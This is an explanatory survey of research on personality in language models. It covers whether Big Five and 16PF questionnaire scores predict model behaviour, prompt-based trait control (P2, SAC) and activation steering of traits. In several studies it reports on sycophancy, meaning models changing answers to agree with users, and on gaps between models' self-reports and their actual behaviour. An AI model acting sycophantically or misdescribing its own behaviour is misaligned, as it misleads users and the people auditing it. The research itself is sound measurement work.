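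The table shows the directions Han and colleagues expected, based on studies of people. A plus sign means a higher trait score should go with more of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | + | − | + | − | unclear |
| Stereotyping | − | − | + | − | + |
| Overconfidence | − | − | + | − | + |
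| Inconsistent confidence | − | − | − | − | + |
| Sycophancy | − | unclear | + | + | + |

Each model took every test 27 times, under different system prompts (general instructions placed before the conversation), temperatures and random seeds. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, which is more than chance would produce, perhaps because a system prompt affected both the test answers and the behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links had the direction that human psychology predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance. For example, higher agreeableness scores went with more sycophancy in the six large models and with less in the six small ones.

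Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, GPT-4o matched the expected direction in 68% of cases and Qwen3 235B in 82%. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

One weakness of this test is that a model's scores could differ only because of the settings. Human studies compare different people, whereas these results compare runs of the same model. If the model's agreeableness score varies at random between runs, the variation doesn't reflect a stable difference that could affect its behaviour. The results therefore show that small fluctuations in a model's scores don't predict what it does, but they don't show whether a consistently more agreeable model would also be more sycophantic.

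Han and colleagues' second experiment partly answers this objection, because it produced large differences in the scores. They used three kinds of prompt to give the models an agreeable persona. All three raised self-reported agreeableness strongly, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Similarly, a self-regulated persona raised self-regulation scores without reliably changing risk-taking. But the sycophancy task accepted only "yes" or "no", so it would have missed an agreeable persona that showed mainly in the model's tone.

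### Questions about a specific act

Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) asked whether the problem lay in the models or in the Big Five. They ran versions of the same four tasks on 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior.

The specific questions named a policy for the task. Before 20 rounds of the card game, for instance, the model rated statements such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" from 1 to 7. In other runs, the statements named a gain-seeking strategy instead. The researchers then scored how closely the model's choices matched that policy. With 27 settings and two policies, each model had 54 runs per task. The Big Five items, such as "worries a lot", mentioned no task, so the researchers correlated each trait with the behaviour itself. They picked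 two traits per task in advance, and the table gives the better of the two.

| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.03 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted the first three behaviours about as well as intentions predict human behaviour, but Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only three were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and only one of those was in the expected direction. However, the confidence intervals for the most predictive traits extend to about 0.2, so the data do not quite rule out a relationship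 as strong as the one in humans.

The averages also combine very different results from different models. Across all the tasks, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.75 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and at −0.53 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the same company.

### How the policy wording affects the result

The specific questions had two advantages over the Big Five. They mentioned the task, which is the advantage Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to test, and they suggested a way of doing it. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is asymmetric, but argue that such questions are useful because they are specific. However, a question that names a policy can also give the model a hint about how to do the task.

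An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in runs with one questionnaire, a model rates its intention to use independent judgement at about 6 out of 7 and does so in about 90% of dilemmas. In runs with another, it rates its intention to defer to the user at about 4 and defers in about 50%. Among runs with the same questionnaire, the rating and the behaviour are unrelated, with standard deviations of half a point and 10 percentage points. The correlation over all the runs is still 0.8, entirely because of the difference between the two questionnaires.

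The real results for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias do form two clusters, one for each policy. As a check, the researchers matched runs with the same settings but different policies and tested whether larger changes in stated intention went with larger changes in behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.46 for risk-taking but fell to −0.02 for sycophancy. The check does not suit the honesty task, because its two policies are not opposites. Although risk-taking had the weakest positive correlation in the main results, its result in this check is the best evidence that answers to specific questions can closely track a model's behaviour.

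The negative correlations for implicit bias may have a similar explanation. The models may have assigned the words in much the same stereotyped way whatever the questionnaire had asked. They would then score badly against the unbiased policy and well against the "fast intuitive" one. If they also endorsed the unbiased policy more strongly, as models with safety training probably would, the correlation would be negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it, but this simpler explanation requires no effort at suppression.

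### What happens in separate conversations

A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If a model has just rated independent judgement highly, that exchange can influence its next answers even if the model has no lasting tendency to be independent. Psychologists call this kind of influence priming.

The researchers tested for priming by putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. The next table shows the models' average behaviour, depending on what came before the task.

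| Earlier in the conversation | Sycophancy: answers changed to agree with the user | Risk-taking: cards turned over per round |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about independent judgement (sycophancy) or cautious play (risk-taking) | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain (sycophancy) or playing for gains (risk-taking) | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |

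The questionnaires changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Even the Big Five items, which aren't about moral dilemmas or cards, made the models less sycophantic and more willing to take risks. An auditor who gave a questionnaire and then tested for sycophancy in the same conversation could badly underestimate how often the model gives in to users.

Separating the conversations removed the correlation for sycophancy. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly stable between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Honesty kept most of its correlation, but nearly all of it came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations of 0.86 or more. Seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or less.

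Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a significant positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the exception in Han and colleagues' study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The Big Five's failure in this experiment calls for caution, because the scores were barely repeatable. When a model answered the questionnaire twice with the same settings, in different conversations, its scores on each trait correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10. The differences between runs were nearly all noise, so they could not have predicted behaviour in another conversation. The researchers therefore repeated the study with 30 characters, such as a retired Saudi businessman. The correlation for openness rose to 0.61, but openness scores still did not predict behaviour in a separate conversation. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism stayed below 0.2, so the repeat was a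 fair test of openness but not of those three traits.

When whole models were compared, those with higher average neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as expected, which favours the Big Five. However, the models that scored highest on openness showed more implicit bias, the reverse of what human studies suggest. These were the only two significant results among eight comparisons, each based on 11 models. Response bias also accounts for most of the differences between models' Big Five scores, as Meyer and colleagues found, so the neuroticism result needs repeating with more models before anyone relies on it.

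### Self-reports and advice in 25 models

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (first released in February 2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues matched the questions to the behaviour but put them in separate prompts. They reworded 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe the advice a model usually gives. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement that the model recommends doing this.

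They then had a language model write 16 situational judgement tests for each statement. In a situational judgement test, the respondent reads about a realistic problem and says what to do about it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked that each scenario tested its statement, which left 2,262 scenarios. Ten more people chose the better action in each. The 25 models gave advice in their own words, but the prompt required them to pick one of two actions. Another model classified the replies.

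For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that a model could not just give the obvious answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Individual models were not reliably more likely to give advice consistent with a statement when they agreed with it more strongly, and for some traits they were less likely to.

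The impulsiveness result is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems. A rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive choices, and people disagreed about these scenarios, so a fairly cautious adviser might recommend the impulsive action in half of them. The scores' failure to rank the models correctly is better evidence, because it doesn't require ratings and choices to share a scale. But with 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a relationship of the size usual in people. The results within single models don't depend on the number of models in the same way, because they draw on many statements.

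The study also shows that asking about the same subject as the behaviour is not enough to predict it. Its statements were closer to the scenarios than Big Five items would have been, but they still described general habits of advice and left out details that the scenarios included. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models about their typical behaviour in everyday agent tasks, such as what they do when a user's requirements conflict. The answers only partly matched what the models did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports an average correlation of just 0.09 between models' answers and human ratings of their behaviour, even though its questions concern habits specific to language models.

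### Would the 16PF predict better?

The successful questions in Kocielnik and colleagues' study were narrow in a different way from the 16PF, so their success doesn't imply that sixteen narrower traits should predict more than five broad ones. Each of the three statements below could be used to predict sycophancy. The first two are invented.

| Level | Statement |
|---|---|
| Broad trait (agreeableness) | I like to get along with people. |
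| Narrow trait (Dominance, reversed) | I give way in arguments. |
| Specific act | I intend to use my own judgement on the moral dilemmas in this study. |

A 16PF item resembles the second statement because it concerns a narrower habit than agreeableness but doesn't mention moral dilemmas, a user's opinion or the present conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the first level with the third, so their results support asking specific questions but don't test the middle level. Taubenfeld and colleagues provide the closest evidence on that level, since assertiveness and impulsiveness are about as narrow as Cattell's traits. They found that self-reports of these traits predicted behaviour poorly.

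Using sixteen narrower traits would not help much either, unless they improved predictions far more for models than they do for people. In the British study of 8,719 adults, very narrow predictors explained about 30% more of the variation than five traits did. If a Big Five trait correlates with a model's behaviour at 0.06, an improvement of that size would raise the correlation to about 0.07. Even doubling the variation explained would raise it only to 0.08.

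In a direct test, researchers would give the same models balanced versions of the sixteen IPIP scales and the fifteen BFI-2 facets, and calculate the five broad scores from the facets. They would choose many different behavioural tasks and write down beforehand which traits should predict each one, for example Dominance for resisting a user's wrong answer and Rule-Consciousness for following an inconvenient instruction. The models would do the tasks in separate conversations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues that pairs narrow facets with matching tasks, so the approach is practical.

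The number of models matters most. A study needs about 194 respondents to reliably detect a correlation of 0.20. This is feasible, since Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models. The researchers would also have to fit their formulas to some model families and test them on others, because sixteen scales fit noise more easily than five. The results would favour Cattell's traits in particular only if they predicted behaviour better than both the Big Five's broad scores and its facets.

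## Do sixteen traits give finer control of a model than five?

Nobody has shown that sixteen traits give finer control than five. *SAC*, apparently the only study to set 16PF traits in language models, could raise and lower models' self-ratings on sixteen traits. But it did not try the same method with five traits or check whether the models behaved differently. Other researchers have set Big Five traits to graded levels and worked with the model's thirty facets, so a developer who wants graded levels or narrow traits doesn't need Cattell's model.

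Control can be finer because each trait has more levels or because there are more traits. A developer who wants a slightly warmer assistant needs more levels of warmth, while one who wants a character to be warm but shy needs separate controls for warmth and shyness. *SAC* offers both more levels and more traits, which makes it harder to tell what the sixteen traits contribute.

### The Machine Personality Inventory and P2

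*SAC* extends two Big Five methods from *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The first, the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), turns questionnaire items, mostly from IPIP, into multiple-choice questions. The model reads a statement about itself, such as "You love to help others", and picks an answer from A ("very accurate") to E ("very inaccurate"). The short version has 120 items and the long one about 1,000.

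Jiang and colleagues reported each trait's average score, from 1 to 5, and how much the item scores varied, since a model with a consistent trait should answer all the items for it similarly. GPT-3.5's standard deviations ranged from 1.22 to 1.76, compared with about 1.0 for people, so the figures don't support their conclusion that it was as consistent as people.

The second method, personality prompting or P2, builds a character description in three steps. The researcher starts with a plain instruction such as "You are an open person", then replaces it with a list of words that psychologists associate with the trait. Finally, the model writes a short portrait of someone who fits those words, which the researcher puts before every question. The table shows GPT-3.5's score on each trait when that trait was the target.

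| Trait | No instruction | Plain instruction | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.54 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 3.75 |

P2 raised all five scores. The plain instruction worked as well as P2 for conscientiousness and extraversion, but telling the model that it was neurotic lowered its neuroticism score. P2 was imprecise, though. Its extraversion portrait raised conscientiousness by 0.71 points, more than the 0.58 points it added to extraversion.

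Jiang and colleagues also tested P2 on free text. GPT-3.5 wrote short essays about what it would do in everyday situations, and people judged whether each essay showed more or less of the trait than one written without P2. For essays meant to show more of a trait, between 68% and 90% of the judgements were correct. For the essay meant to show low conscientiousness, only 45% were, no better than guessing. About 50 people judged the P2 essays, but there was only one essay for each trait and direction, so these figures may reflect the particular essays more than the method.

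P2 can aim for the high or low end of a trait but has no setting in between. *SAC* set out to fill this gap.

### PERS-16

Adithya Chittem, Aishna Shrivastava and colleagues released *SAC* in June 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They replaced the MPI's items with the 163 IPIP items that approximate the 16PF (thirteen for Intellect and ten for each other trait) and called the result PERS-16. They gave it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

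PERS-16 approximates the 16PF but is not the same test. IPIP calls the PERS-16 scales preliminary, and in a sample of 501 adults they correlated with their 16PF counterparts at 0.66 on average, or 0.86 after correcting for unreliability. The match is closest for Orderliness, which correlates at 0.77 with the 16PF's Perfectionism, and weaker for Distrust, which correlates at 0.57 with Vigilance.

The IPIP names can also be misleading. Friendliness corresponds to Social Boldness, and Introversion corresponds to Self-Reliance, so the Introversion scale covers only part of what people usually mean by introversion. The table gives the average scores from the 2025 version, before any attempt to change them.

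| IPIP scale | 16PF factor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Warmth | 4.60 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Intellect | Reasoning | 4.62 | 4.15 | 4.38 |
| Emotional Stability | Emotional Stability | 4.60 | 4.70 | 5.00 |
| Assertiveness | Dominance | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| Gregariousness | Liveliness | 2.80 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Dutifulness | Rule-Consciousness | 3.40 | 4.20 | 3.40 |
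| Friendliness | Social Boldness | 3.40 | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Sensitivity | Sensitivity | 3.80 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Distrust | Vigilance | 2.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Imagination | Abstractedness | 3.40 | 3.10 | 2.50 |
| Reserve | Privateness | 3.60 | 2.40 | 3.10 |
| Anxiety | Apprehension | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.70 |
| Complexity | Openness to Change | 4.60 | 4.90 | 4.60 |
| Introversion | Self-Reliance | 3.20 | 2.30 | 3.60 |
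| Orderliness | Perfectionism | 3.80 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Emotionality | Tension | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

Chittem and colleagues argue that the pattern reflects deliberate shaping by the developers. People's scores usually average near the midpoint, and an Emotional Stability of 5.00 and an Emotionality of 1.10 are far from it. These scores don't support the researchers' claim that the models score like people, which they take as further proof that models behave like humans. The self-descriptions of all three models are warm, clever, calm and trusting, the same flattering profile that models tend to produce on Big Five tests.

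### Two models with nearly the same extraversion

The PERS-16 scores can show differences between narrow traits that an average hides. Five of the scales correspond to the primary factors that make up the 16PF's global Extraversion. High scores on two of them, Reserve and Introversion, indicate low extraversion, so we reverse these scores by subtracting each from 6.

| Component | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Difference |
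|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.60 | 4.70 | −0.10 |
| Gregariousness | 2.80 | 2.20 | +0.60 |
| Friendliness | 3.40 | 3.20 | +0.20 |
| Reserve, reversed | 2.40 | 2.90 | −0.50 |
| Introversion, reversed | 2.80 | 2.40 | +0.40 |
| Average | 3.20 | 3.08 | +0.12 |

GPT-4o and Gemini have almost equal averages, but GPT-4o's self-ratings are higher for liveliness and enjoyment of company, and Gemini's are higher for being forthcoming about itself. The equal weights are only for illustration, since the official 16PF scoring uses its own weights and different items.

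These differences may be noise, because each score averages only ten answers and those answers varied a lot. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the published variances imply a standard error of about 0.5 for the difference in Gregariousness and 0.6 for Reserve. Neither difference is much larger than its standard error. The example still shows why someone might want narrow scores.

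### Why P2 seemed to fail on sixteen traits

Chittem and colleagues first tried P2 on the sixteen traits. They used a language model to help write a portrait of someone high in each trait, then asked all 163 questions after each portrait, which gave 2,608 answers per model. The score for the target trait should have risen, but it fell for 11 of the 16 traits in Claude and 10 in Gemini, and for only three in GPT-4o. When the prompt described Claude as warm, its Warmth score dropped from 4.90 to 2.30.

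They concluded that methods designed for five broad factors don't carry over smoothly to a finer set of traits. Claude's scores suggest a different explanation. The last column below shows what a respondent would score by answering "very inaccurate" to every item. Warmth has seven positive and three negative items, so its score would be (7 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 10 = 2.20.

| Target trait | Positive and negative items | Claude before P2 | Claude after P2 | "Very inaccurate" throughout |
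|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 7 + 3 | 4.90 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Intellect | 8 + 5 | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.54 |
| Emotional Stability | 5 + 5 | 4.70 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| Distrust | 6 + 4 | 1.50 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Anxiety | 7 + 3 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Orderliness | 5 + 5 | 4.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Thirteen of Claude's sixteen scores after P2 are within 0.1 of this pattern. Claude probably gave nearly the same answer to every item, whatever the portrait said. If the scoring was accidentally reversed, answering "very accurate" to every item would give the same scores. If Claude did answer uniformly, it did not become colder when told to be warm, and the rise in its Distrust score doesn't show that P2 worked. The cause could be the prompt, the scoring or Claude itself, but it has little to do with the number of traits.

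GPT-4o's results are further evidence that narrow traits were not the problem. Under P2 it reached the maximum of 5.00 on Warmth, Emotional Stability, Assertiveness, Gregariousness and Introversion. Simple prompts had also worked well on an earlier model from the same company. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reports an average score of 95.2 for GPT-4 when three prompting methods were used to induce eight traits, compared with 73.3 for the much smaller Llama2-7B-chat. The falls in Gemini's scores are harder to explain, because the scores don't fit the "very inaccurate" pattern. One of the falls was in Emotional Stability, which was already at 5.00 and could only fall or stay the same.

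### How SAC sets a level

The study's method, Specific Attribute Control (SAC), lets the researcher ask for a trait at a level from 1 to 5. The prompt defines the trait, states the level, and lists adjectives for each of the five levels. For Warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", level 3 is "friendly, attentive, genuinely supportive", and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive".

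The model then rates its behaviour from 1 to 5. Chittem and colleagues chose three behaviours per trait from the IPIP items and asked about each in five ways: its frequency, its depth, the threshold for showing it, and the model's effort and willingness to show it. A frequency question for Warmth is "How often do you cheer people up?", with answers from "never" to "all the time".

They first asked these questions without setting a level, to get a baseline. This took 16 traits × 3 behaviours × 5 kinds of question, or 240 questions per model. Then they set each trait to levels 1, 3 and 5 in turn and asked all 240 questions about the sixteen traits again each time, which took 16 × 3 × 240 = 11,520 questions per model. They did not test levels 2 and 4.

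In all three models, the self-ratings fell well below the baseline at level 1, stayed near it at level 3 and rose above it at level 5. Chittem and colleagues concluded that graded control is much more consistent than P2's all-or-nothing approach.

The low end of the 16PF's Warmth factor is reserved and detached, but SAC's lowest level is still mildly warm, so SAC has no adjectives for a developer who wants a cold character.

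### Does the model change, or only its rating?

A model can produce SAC's main result by repeating the number in its prompt. The prompt gives it a level from 1 to 5 and then asks for a rating from 1 to 5. Claude's baseline for Warmth was 3.20, so if it answered with the level in the prompt, its score would change by −2.20 at level 1, −0.20 at level 3 and +1.80 at level 5. Chittem and colleagues report the same pattern of a large fall, little change and a clear rise.

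Following the instruction is not a failure, since a developer who asks for level 5 wants level 5. But a rating of 5 for cheering people up doesn't show that the model will cheer people up more in conversation. In Han and colleagues' experiment, an agreeable persona changed models' self-reports far more than their sycophancy. Jiang and colleagues at least had people read text that the model wrote under P2, a step that SAC's evaluation did not include.

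The comparison with P2 isn't like for like either, because the two methods were tested with different questions and baselines. Claude's baseline Warmth score was 4.90 in the P2 test, so it could rise by only 0.10, but in the SAC test it could rise by 1.80. A fair test of graded levels would use the same questions for both methods.

A more basic problem is that the two tests gave very different baseline results for Claude, even though both were supposed to measure the same sixteen traits with no trait set.

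| Trait | Claude in PERS-16 | Claude in the SAC baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.90 | 3.20 |
| Emotional Stability | 4.70 | 3.30 |
| Distrust | 1.50 | 3.80 |
| Anxiety | 2.20 | 3.50 |
| Emotionality | 1.10 | 3.20 |

Claude scores as warm and trusting on the first test, but as more distrustful than warm on the second. Across all sixteen traits, its two sets of scores correlate at only 0.10. The correlations for GPT-4o and Gemini are higher, at 0.46 and 0.48, but still low for two measures of the same traits. All of Claude's scores on the second test lie between 3.0 and 3.9, as they would if it tended to choose answers slightly above the midpoint whatever the question.

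Chittem and colleagues interpret scores near 3 as moderate levels of a trait, but contradictory answers can also average out to such a score. GPT-4o's baseline for Introversion was 3.50, with a variance of 3.45. The largest possible variance for that average is 3.75, which requires every answer to be a 1 or a 5, so GPT-4o must have chosen the extremes nearly every time rather than describing itself as moderately introverted.

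The researchers acknowledge that questionnaire-style answers may miss deeper tendencies in behaviour, especially because models have no lasting internal states. They also say that differences between models may come from training data or design as well as the prompts, and that they don't know whether the method would work with other personality frameworks. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer ones.

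### Sixteen traits are not sixteen independent controls

In theory, five levels of sixteen traits allow 5¹⁶ profiles, or about 150 billion, compared with 3,125 for five traits. A developer could reach all of them only by changing each trait without affecting the others, which SAC did not achieve. For each target trait, Chittem and colleagues looked for the two traits that changed most alongside it. Some of their results follow.

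| Trait turned up | Traits that rose | Traits that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | None listed | Reserve, Distrust |
| Intellect | Sensitivity, Complexity | None listed |
| Emotional Stability | None listed | Anxiety |
| Assertiveness | None listed | Reserve |
| Gregariousness | None listed | Introversion, Reserve |
| Dutifulness | Orderliness | None listed |
| Distrust | Anxiety, Reserve | None listed |

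The published table lists reserve among the traits for seven of its thirteen targets. Adjusting any of those seven would probably also change how private the model claimed to be.

Chittem and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that models have internalised coherent personality structures. The directions make psychological sense, and they can't come from simply repeating a number, because the prompt gives no level for the other traits. But the prompt includes a statement that the adjustment "may affect other traits differently" and an instruction to rate each one with that in mind. A model that has learned which traits go together in people, as earlier studies suggest models have, would give these answers when asked to work out the consequences.

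Linked traits are useful for creating a believable character, since warm people do tend to be trusting. They are a nuisance for anyone who wants an unusual combination. Suppose that raising Warmth by one point lowers Reserve by 0.6, and raising Reserve by one point lowers Warmth by 0.6. A developer who wants a warm but private character, one point higher on both, has to find increases *w* and *r* such that

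*w* − 0.6*r* = 1 and *r* − 0.6*w* = 1

Both controls must go up by 2.5 points to gain one point, but from the midpoint of a five-point scale they can go up by only two. These numbers are invented, and real effects may not add up so neatly, but strongly linked controls always make some combinations hard to reach.

SAC's experiments set only one trait at a time, so they could not show whether a model can play a character who is bold but cold, and another who is warm but shy. Chittem and colleagues leave setting several traits at once to future work. Such combinations are the main reason to want sixteen traits instead of five. Until someone produces both characters, the extra traits provide more detailed ratings but no proven extra control.

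### The missing comparison with five traits

The study compares two ways of setting sixteen traits. It never uses SAC with five traits, so it can't show that sixteen give better control. Jiang and colleagues' P2 results can't supply the missing comparison, because they come from a different model and questionnaire.

A fair comparison would start with a set of target characters, some with unusual combinations of traits. Researchers would describe each character in the same kind of prompt, using levels of the Big Five, the fifteen BFI-2 facets or the sixteen IPIP traits. People who didn't know the targets would then read conversations with the model and rate the character they saw. The best framework would get closest to the targets with the fewest unwanted changes.

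A comparison of the two frameworks would benefit from a condition with no framework, because a prompt can contain any words. A developer who wants a bold but cold character can write "be bold but cold". When researchers set traits by prompting, a framework mainly provides a checklist of traits to consider and a way to measure the result. The number of traits restricts control more in methods that need a separate control for each trait, such as those that change a model's internal activations.

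### Finer control within the Big Five

Serapio-García and colleagues had already set the Big Five at nine levels in 2023. Chittem and colleagues cite them but describe earlier methods as treating traits as either on or off, which is true of P2. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) made the levels more precise by putting numerical trait scores into the prompt. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with the requested ones at close to 1, although Llama 3 8B did poorly on openness. These were questionnaire scores too, so the models may again have been following the number.

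PsychAdapter avoids that problem because it shapes the text itself. According to Vanderbilt University's *Today's AI talks like nobody new research gives it real personality* (2026), the method feeds trait scores, such as +3 for extraversion and −2 for neuroticism, into the model's processing layers, and the model's writing reflects the combination. Graded control therefore doesn't require the 16PF.

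Setting several traits at once is difficult even with the Big Five. *Vibe Check* (2025) notes that no existing prompting method had been shown to hold all five at a medium level at once. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* describes a method that adds traits one at a time and adjusts each new control for the changes already made. Sixteen traits form 120 pairs in which one trait could interfere with the other, compared with ten pairs for the Big Five.

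Some researchers have also moved to narrower traits within the Big Five. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* suggests that its steering may have been unreliable partly because each broad trait combines very different items, and *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) uses the thirty NEO facets to generate contrasting examples of behaviour. The most relevant results come from *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026), in which Tang, Wan and colleagues built a separate control for each facet.

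Tang and colleagues had a language model write 15,000 short sentences, half showing a facet and half showing its opposite in the same situation. From these they derived a direction in the model's internal activations for each of the thirty facets. For each question, the model first identifies the relevant facets, and the system adds only those directions. They then had two small open models play 26 characters and answer questions about specific situations, while GPT-4o judged the characters' traits. The table shows how often GPT-4o's judgements matched all five of a character's traits.

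| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play without personality control | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Prompt describing the level of each trait | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Facet directions | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Facet directions and prompt | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The improvement is large, even though each character accounts for almost four percentage points. But the prompt and the facet directions differ in other ways besides the number of traits, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from using thirty facets instead of five. The scoring also covers only the five broad traits. If a character should be trusting but boastful, a model that played them as suspicious but modest could still get the right score for agreeableness.

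Tang and colleagues' check on their sentences suggests that facets of the same trait are hard to tell apart. They trained a classifier to identify which facet each sentence expressed, and it scored 78.4% on a measure that balances missed facets against false matches. Only 6.2% of its errors confused facets from different Big Five traits. The rest confused facets of the same trait, and finer control depends on telling those facets apart.

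## What else changes when one trait is turned up or down?

Changing one trait in a language model usually changes others, and it can also make the model's answers less accurate or less honest. Using narrower traits doesn't remove the problem. In an experiment with twenty narrow patterns of behaviour, a control built for one pattern shifted the model's choices on unrelated patterns about half as much as on the intended one.

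### How steering works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model writes, without retraining it or altering the prompt.

To build a control for extraversion, researchers first collect contrasting texts, such as a model's replies to the same questions when told to be outgoing and when told to be reserved. They average the activations over each set at one layer and subtract:

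*v* = average for outgoing texts − average for reserved texts

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. To steer, they add a scaled copy of it to the activations *h* at that layer whenever the model processes a token:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* should make the writing more outgoing, and a negative one more reserved. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 1) for the outgoing texts and (1, 2) for the reserved ones, then *v* is the difference, (2, −1). With *α* at 0.5, adding *αv* changes activations of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5).

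Researchers can also use a direction as a probe, which detects a trait without changing anything. They multiply each activation by the matching number in *v* and add the results. In the example, the average outgoing text scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the average reserved text scores 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the term persona vectors for directions built in this way from a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy, hallucination or evil. The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets of texts, including differences the researchers didn't intend. If the outgoing replies are also longer and more careless, the direction will partly reflect length and carelessness too.

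### Steering the Big Five

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Michel Frising and Daniel Balcells looked for Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They had the model answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain each answer. They used the explanations as character descriptions, asked the model ten other questions in each role, and recorded its activations. They used regression, rather than subtracting averages, to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

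Used as probes, the directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, especially in the middle and later layers. They also overlapped little with one another, but this is weak evidence that the model keeps the five traits separate, because even random directions are nearly at right angles to each other in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Steering was less reliable, which suggests that a direction that predicts a trait does not necessarily control it. The researchers gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. With the best extraversion direction, changing *α* moved the model's choices from one end of the scale to the other, but half of the statements came from the questionnaire used to build the direction. When the prompt also described an extravert, steering had no effect at any strength.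 It also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, and stronger steering produced gibberish.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used the six NEO facets of each Big Five trait to broaden their contrasting examples. For each trait they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, spread evenly over the facets. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each trait they chose one feature that separated the two kinds of reaction and changed the model's replies in the expected direction, so the individual facets had no separate controls.

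They tested the five features on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model. The model had to advise users in realistic situations and choose one of the listed options. The table shows how often the model's valid answers favoured the high end of the trait, and compares the features with directions found by subtracting averages.

| Trait | No steering | Feature, up / down | Averaged difference, up / down |
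|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 61% / 35% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% / 83% | 72% / 76% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 30% / 14% |
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 81% / 42% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 93% / 13% |

The features moved every trait in the intended direction, although openness barely changed, and at least 94% of the answers remained valid. The averaged differences changed openness and agreeableness more, but they lowered extraversion and conscientiousness even when they were meant to raise them. For neuroticism, they left only 14% to 28% of the answers valid, so the 93% in the table means little. The comparison is biased towards the features, because the researchers applied the averaged differences at the layers where the features worked and did not tune the strength of the differences.

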